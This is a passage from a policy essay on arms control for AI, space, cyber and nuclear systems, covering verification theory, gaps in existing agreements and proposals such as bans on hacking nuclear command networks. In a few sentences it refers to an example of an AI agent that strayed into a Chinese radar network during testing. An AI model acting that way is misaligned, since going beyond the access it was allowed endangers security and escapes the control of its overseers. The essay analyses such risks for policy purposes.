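Others doubt that the channel would survive a quarrel. China has suspended military contacts before, and the AI talks depend on an unsteady trade relationship. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new restrictions as a test of the détente. A technical office that exchanges routine messages every week would probably be harder to shut down than a line that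 only ministers use.

The strongest objection to the channel is that it does not limit what agents can do, where companies test them or which networks governments break into. Politicians may still present it as proof that they have dealt with the danger. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

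If McGuire is right, the realistic alternative to the channel is no agreement, and a line that shortens one dangerous misunderstanding would be worth the small effort of setting it up. That is a good reason to build it, but it doesn't justify doing nothing else. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Either government could also, on its own, require companies to test agents like the one in the example on machines without internet access. That would have prevented this intrusion, though not one by an agent already released to customers.

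## Why separate agreements miss combined risks, and what could link them

Washington could use the US-China channel to explain that an AI agent had strayed into a Chinese radar network, but the channel puts no limit on the agent, the radar or the missiles the radar is designed to detect. The other agreements have similar gaps in different areas.

| Case | What it limits | Whom it binds | How others can check | What it misses |
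|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict, as it applied to Operation Spider Web | Targets and methods of attack | Every state at war | Evidence from the scene | Whether a lawful target belongs to a nuclear force |
| Moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests (2022) | Tests that create debris | The United States and some three dozen others, by pledge | Radars and telescopes | Wartime attacks, jamming, hacking, close approaches |
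| Keep-out zones (proposed in 2021) | Close approaches in high orbits | Nobody yet | Radars and telescopes | Jamming, hacking, private satellites |
| ABM Treaty (1972–2002) | Interceptors, launchers and radars | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Satellites | Software that finds missiles before launch |
| Accident and launch notices (1971, 1988) | Nothing; they require warnings | The United States and Russia | Satellites for launches, almost nothing for interference | Software that acts before anyone can send a message |
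| Human-control pledges (2022, 2024) | Letting software make nuclear decisions | The United States, Britain and France (2022); the United States and China (2024) | Almost no way | AI in conventional forces |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Careless use of military AI | 54 states by March 2024, by pledge | Published policies | Nuclear forces that well-tested AI makes easier to find |
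| Draft rules on autonomous weapons | Weapons that choose their own targets | Nobody yet | States review their own weapons | Decision-support software, most cyber tools and satellites |
| US-China AI channel (2026) | Nothing; it carries warnings | The United States and China, on terms not yet public | Unknown | The warning systems an AI agent might disturb |

Whether outsiders can check a rule depends more on what it covers than on its legal force. Although the test moratorium is not legally binding, anyone with a good radar would see a breach. The 1971 duty to report interference with warning systems is binding, but a government could break it for years without anyone finding out.

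Compliance is harder to check when an agreement is broad. The Political Declaration covers more technology than anything else in the table except the law of armed conflict, and outsiders can observe very little that would show whether states are following it. The ABM Treaty covered a short list of equipment, and the United States detected a breach by satellite. That treaty is also the only entry in the table that capped how many weapons a state could have. Nearly all the newer texts deal with conduct or communication.

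### Why the gaps persist

There are at least five reasons for these gaps, and better drafting would fix only some of them.

Most treaties work by counting objects, but software can change what an object does without changing the count. For example, an update could help a radar follow a faster missile, and an inspector would still count the same number of radars.

A government's restraint in one domain also depends on what its rivals do in others. Zhao (2022) writes that the nuclear rivalry between the United States and China, once fairly insulated, increasingly spills over into missile defence, space, anti-submarine warfare, AI and cyber operations. China has little reason to cap its missiles while the United States is free to improve the sensors that find them and the interceptors that stop them. States also use satellites to verify nuclear limits, so a state that expects to lose its satellites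 early in a crisis has less reason to trust those limits.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and argues that AI may affect all three at once. If a new system raised each by half, three officials who each watched a different factor would report a 50 percent increase, but the overall risk would more than triple (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4).

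The states that matter also differ by domain. The United States and Russia had by far the largest nuclear arsenals, so they could make New START on their own. In February 2026 an American official in Geneva said the next era of arms control would need to involve "more than just Russia", according to Space War. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, destroyed part of a nuclear force. Companies matter too. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, worries that Elon Musk could start or stop a country's Starlink satellite internet service out of personal preference. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, but Musk does not take part in arms control talks.

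Forums and ministries also work separately. The hacking of a ground station that serves a missile-warning satellite could come up in the UN's space talks, its cyber talks or a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and delegates at each could reasonably treat it as another forum's subject. Wan adds that ministries within one government may disagree about how escalatory an act is. He also points out that the chemical weapons convention has a scientific advisory board, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty lags in tracking new technology.

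### What inspectors might see

The fifth reason is that inspecting shared equipment can reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see how to win a war. In their account, this is why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms, even though arming is expensive and they could in principle negotiate the same outcome without it. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they don't, because rivals could let inspectors look everywhere.

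If spies and satellites can catch a cheat, the two sides need no inspectors. Slightly simplified, the condition for such a deal is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, before the rival can react, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a failed attempt. S is the most the rival can offer for compliance, G is how much more the cheat would gain from having the new weapon than from being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is the incentive to cheat.

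With invented values of λ = 10 percent, G = 50, k = 1 and S = 10, the temptation is 4. If spies notice half of the failed attempts, the expected loss is 5.5 and the deal holds. If they notice only 5 percent, the loss is about 1.5 and the deal fails. Inspectors could raise the detection rate again. But if they also learned where the other side was weak, the state that sent them might do better by attacking, so the other side would refuse to let them in.

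Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three settings:

- **Iraq after 1991:** Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that hid his weapons programmes. The same office protected his life, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He obstructed inspections of these places even after the programmes had ended, and Washington took that as a sign of guilt.
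- **The years between the world wars:** Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on armies and air forces did, and Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how empty its military stores were.
- **The Cold War:** In talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used narrower ones, including a sensor at a factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

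These arms races are not a random sample, but they account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the theory explains something important. It explains less about governments that do not want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a bargain before verification matters, and that today they do not seem to be.

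In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) assess which technologies make the problem worst by looking at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. A widely used technology is risky to inspect because inspectors who come to see one thing will also learn about many others.

| | Few uses | Many military and civilian uses |
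|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits with few or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Limits with intrusive inspections: nuclear material | The "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies into 29 episodes because some changed category over time. The dead zone produced only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The pattern is striking, but Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves, and only two episodes fall in the most promising group.

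### Do the theories fit satellites and AI?

Satellites are a good example because they moved from the best category to the worst. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would struggle to hide bombs in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections. By the late 1970s spacecraft could dock, and armed forces and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes. In talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused but could not find a way to prove it harmless. A 1984 report to Congress said that the inspections needed would risk revealing too much. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

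Poor relations between the two countries could also help explain this, but they are not enough on their own, because the last round failed in the same years that the two agreed to inspect each other's missiles. Reagan's wish to keep his space weapons programme probably contributed. The current dispute over Cosmos 2553 also suggests that the confidence of the 1960s has gone.

The two theories give different reasons why missile limits failed in 1964 but succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that observers could tell missiles from space rockets by 1972, because missiles had moved into silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Better sensors may make more limits possible if Coe and Vaynman are right. But if Vaynman and Volpe are right, sharper images of a repair satellite will not help much, because they won't show whether it is meant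 for repair or attack.

For AI, both theories predict failure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that treaty checks rest on physical measurements. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI model will do.

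The problem is worse when a side can cheat quickly. Coe and Vaynman assume that a cheater can do little before the other side reacts, but a military could update thousands of drones overnight. If λ rises to 50 percent in the example, the temptation to cheat becomes 24, while the threatened loss is only 10 even if detection is certain.

Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable", which goes further than their evidence. Their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and leave out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is much of what military AI does. Governments have also barely tried to negotiate limits on it, so the lack of a treaty is weak evidence that the obstacles can't be overcome. The INF sensor worked by checking one narrow fact, and a rule about hardware, such as requiring a one-way data link between a warning system and an AI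 program, might work the same way.

Entanglement makes inspection more costly still, because anyone who inspected a dual-use satellite would learn about both of its missions.

### The case for narrow agreements

Even so, there is a case for negotiating one subject at a time, because most of what has worked was narrow. The Quincy Institute describes the main agreements between Washington and Moscow as generally limited in scope. The naval treaties restrained the building of large warships for over a decade, while talks on general disarmament failed. The launch notification agreement of 1988 has outlasted far more ambitious treaties.

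If negotiations link several subjects, a dispute over one can block all the others. Suppose four issues each have a 60 percent chance of agreement. Separate talks would settle two or three on average, but a package that needs all four would succeed only 13 percent of the time. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep nuclear cuts. Gorbachev tied the cuts to limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement. In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to settle intermediate-range missiles separately, and they signed the INF Treaty that December.

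A government that opposes a limit can also call for a broader one, as Russia did when it vetoed the 2024 resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit.

Several narrow rules might together cover a combined risk. If the risk is a product of three factors, three separate rules that each halve one factor will cut it to an eighth, even if their negotiators never coordinate.

The cases support this argument best for accidents, which happen only if every step in a chain of events occurs. In 1995, one notice reaching the right people would have prevented the alarm over the Norwegian rocket. A hotline agreement or a rule about satellites can break such a chain without mentioning AI.

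The argument is much weaker for weapons that become dangerous together. In the example of the 100 interceptors, the threat to country B came from combining a legal defence with legal tracking software. No rule covered the software, so no agreement reduced its part in the threat. Narrow limits can also shift competition to weapons they don't cover. The naval powers spent less on large warships but kept arming in other ways, and two of the weapons Putin presented in 2018 fell outside New START.

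The arithmetic about packages also holds only if linking issues leaves the odds of agreement unchanged. In 1972 linking them probably improved the odds, since each side had more reason to limit its missiles if the other limited its defences. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the ABM Treaty lasted because it served people whether they wanted disarmament, stability or an American advantage. A treaty with a narrow scope can still offer something to people with each of these aims.

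### Trading one kind of weapon for another

The obvious modern trade is for the United States to cap its interceptors and China to cap its missiles. China would gain confidence that it could retaliate, and the United States would face fewer warheads.

The United States and China would need to agree on how many warheads China would cut in exchange for the United States giving up interceptors. If an interceptor works half the time, and interceptors fail independently, it takes five to be about 97 percent sure of stopping a warhead. If it works nine times in ten, two are enough. American planners who believe the lower figure would think 100 interceptors could stop about 20 warheads, while Chinese planners who fear the higher one would think they could stop 50. This disagreement makes a deal easier, because the United States should be willing to give up the interceptors for a cut of more than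 20 warheads, and China should be willing to cut up to 50.

Satellites could count silos and launchers on both sides, though interceptors in orbit might be hard to tell from other satellites. Satellites would not detect improvements in tracking software.

Putting different types of weapons under one limit can also make the limit easier to check. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* discusses a single limit on nuclear and conventional missiles with ranges above 500 km. If every such missile counts, inspectors don't have to find out which ones carry nuclear warheads. But each side would have to limit conventional missiles that it expects to use in a war.

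North Korea is a large obstacle to the trade because the United States wants interceptors against North Korean missiles whatever China does. China also avoids discussing numbers, and the Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* notes that Beijing's white paper of November 2025 puts more emphasis on emerging domains such as AI than on reductions or openness about China's nuclear build-up. Russia objects to Golden Dome too, but if it joined the talks, Washington would presumably ask about Russia's nuclear torpedo.

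Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that no such bargain is possible because China and Russia want to overturn the status quo that the United States calls stability. This may well explain why appeals to "stability" persuade so few people in Moscow and Beijing. But the Soviet Union also disliked the status quo, and it still signed treaties when it wanted what they offered.

States can also adopt a package in parts. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi designed five measures that China, Russia and the United States could adopt individually or together, so disagreement over one would not have to block the others.

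### Rules on behaviour

Because a satellite's purpose is hard to see, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with technologies in the dead zone. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) develops this into a programme for the United States and China. It proposes informal promises, made jointly or separately, that cover several domains and need no treaty. For example, the two governments might discourage early attacks on warning satellites and cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, or pledge not to test missiles that pass through low orbit to arrive from an unexpected direction.

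Both countries would gain from such rules, though the United States has more warning satellites to protect. Other states can often detect a breach, such as a satellite entering a keep-out zone, by its effects. But, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, they may detect it only after the damage is done. A promise to spare warning satellites would matter most on the first day of a war, but it would also be least reliable then.

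The main political difficulty is deciding what counts as responsible behaviour. Kühn and Williams concede that the United States and its allies have led most of the recent efforts, and that informal rules tend to favour the powerful. China's priority would be fewer American patrols, as in the argument over hotlines. According to Jiang, Beijing blames the "unilateralism" of certain countries more than the technologies.

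China has proposed its own rule on behaviour. IISS's *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals* (2024) describes this as a treaty or political statement in which China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France would promise never to use nuclear weapons first against one another. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts think such a policy would simplify nuclear command systems and ease the time pressure that makes AI dangerous in them.

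A promise not to use nuclear weapons first would in a way link every domain, since losing a satellite would be less frightening if nobody planned to strike first. China already makes this promise, so it would give up nothing. The United States has not agreed, probably mainly because it would give up a threat it uses to protect its allies. The promise also would not stop a launch based on a false alarm, because a leader who believed enemy missiles were already flying would not think of the launch as first use.

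### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

The United States and the Soviet Union once covered several technologies in a single agreement on military conduct. Their top military officers signed it in Moscow on 12 June 1989, and the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) reproduces the text. Military officers also led the negotiations, which was a first according to CISAC's *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*.

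The agreement covers four kinds of activity:

- entering the other country's territory by accident or in an emergency
- using a laser in a way that could injure people or damage equipment
- hampering the other side's forces in a "Special Caution Area" that both have agreed on
- interfering with command networks in a way that could cause injury or damage

Forces that intend to use a dangerous laser near the other side must try to warn it first. If one side's forces detect interference with their network and think the other side is causing it, they "may inform" the other side, which must stop the interference if it finds that it is responsible. A joint commission meets at least once a year to discuss compliance.

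Both militaries gained protection for their crews, who would notice most breaches, such as a laser hitting the cockpit. The agreement was possible partly because it required so little. It applies only in peacetime and when the two forces are close to each other. American and Soviet officials said it concerned unintentional acts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*.

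Those limits exclude most of the modern problem. A hacker in Moscow who breaks into a network in Nebraska is too far away to be covered. The definition of aircraft excludes spacecraft, so a ground laser that dazzles a satellite isn't covered either. Jamming a nearby warship's satellite link might be covered, because the definition of a command network includes any system that carries signals to forces.

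Wan recommends updating the 1989 agreement for new technology. An updated version could include satellites, drop the distance condition for interference with nuclear warning systems, and replace "may inform" with "must inform". Such updates are possible even when relations are poor, as in 2021, when Norway and Russia extended their agreement on incidents at sea to cover remotely operated deep-sea vehicles. But Russia invaded Ukraine the next year, and China is not a party to the 1989 agreement. The 1989 text is still a useful model because it covers a wide range of technology in a narrow set of circumstances, which avoids much of the trouble with linkage.

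### A ban on hacking nuclear command systems

In 2014, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that the United States, China and Russia promise not to attack one another's nuclear command systems, according to Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018). The first proposal in NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) is a similar commitment between the United States and Russia that also covers nuclear weapons and warning systems. Jiang proposes that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack the AI inside these systems, including by corrupting its data.

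Every nuclear-armed state would gain some protection against false alarms and lost orders, but some would lose a weapon. Jiang notes that the United States has long worked on ways to disable missiles before launch, partly by cutting them off from their commanders. Washington may want such tools mainly against North Korea, but Beijing cannot be sure of that. Russia in Global Affairs' *When Cyber Meets Nuclear*, which argues for a moratorium, suggests that both the United States and Russia may be trying to develop ways to hack each other's nuclear systems.

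The victim would be the most likely to discover a breach, by finding foreign code in its network. Publishing the proof would show the intruder what the victim can detect, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies even without inspectors. The ban would also face the same difficulty over spying as the norm Acton suggested.

Shared equipment makes it hard to draw a boundary around nuclear systems. Jiang points out that a nuclear command network may include many civilian and conventional parts. A confidential list of forbidden targets would define the boundary, but an enemy could use it to choose what to attack. A report quoted by Common Dreams (2023) recommends that governments instead separate nuclear and conventional systems as they replace old equipment. A smaller nuclear network would be easier to declare off limits, but also easier for an enemy to recognise.

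American and Russian officials began to discuss putting nuclear command systems off limits in 2021, according to Wan. The United States suspended the wider dialogue on strategic stability after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

A ban on planting code in warning networks would probably do some good even if nobody could verify it. An American officer who wanted to plant code in a Russian network would need someone senior to approve breaking a presidential promise, and some requests would be refused. The ban would help less if a Russian officer found American code anyway, because he would then have to wonder why Washington had thought it worth the risk.

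### Mapping escalation together

Wan's main proposal for SIPRI is less demanding than any of these. Governments would work through scenarios that cross domains, and would tell one another which systems they value most and which acts they would find especially escalatory. They could start with allies, in wargames and exercises, and include rivals as relations improve. Wan also wants regional forums and existing UN groups to put the subject on their agendas, and the chairs of those groups to keep in regular contact.

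Suppose American and Chinese officials consider a war over Taiwan in which the United States loses two warning satellites to a Chinese attack. Each delegation privately writes down why China attacked the satellites and what the United States would do next. If the Chinese write "to protect our ships from missile defences" and the Americans write "to prepare a nuclear strike", the exercise has revealed the risk Acton calls misinterpreted warning, for little more than the cost of travel.

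States with small intelligence services would learn the most, and those without nuclear weapons would get a chance to say what worries them. Although no one could breach such an exercise, a government might exaggerate by calling all its satellites vital in the hope of protecting them all. A rule that each side may name only ten systems would force it to choose, but an enemy might then treat the systems it left out as acceptable targets.

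Governments have been reluctant partly because vagueness is useful to them. American nuclear forces are meant to deter "all forms of strategic attack", and if officials specified which attacks on satellites count, they would also reveal which do not. Wan adds that governments tend to assume they can already control escalation.

Experts have tried a smaller version. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) brought American and Chinese specialists together to study cyber threats to nuclear command. Jiang writes that none of its points entered American or Chinese policy. That is a reason to involve officials, including some from the commands that would carry out the attacks.
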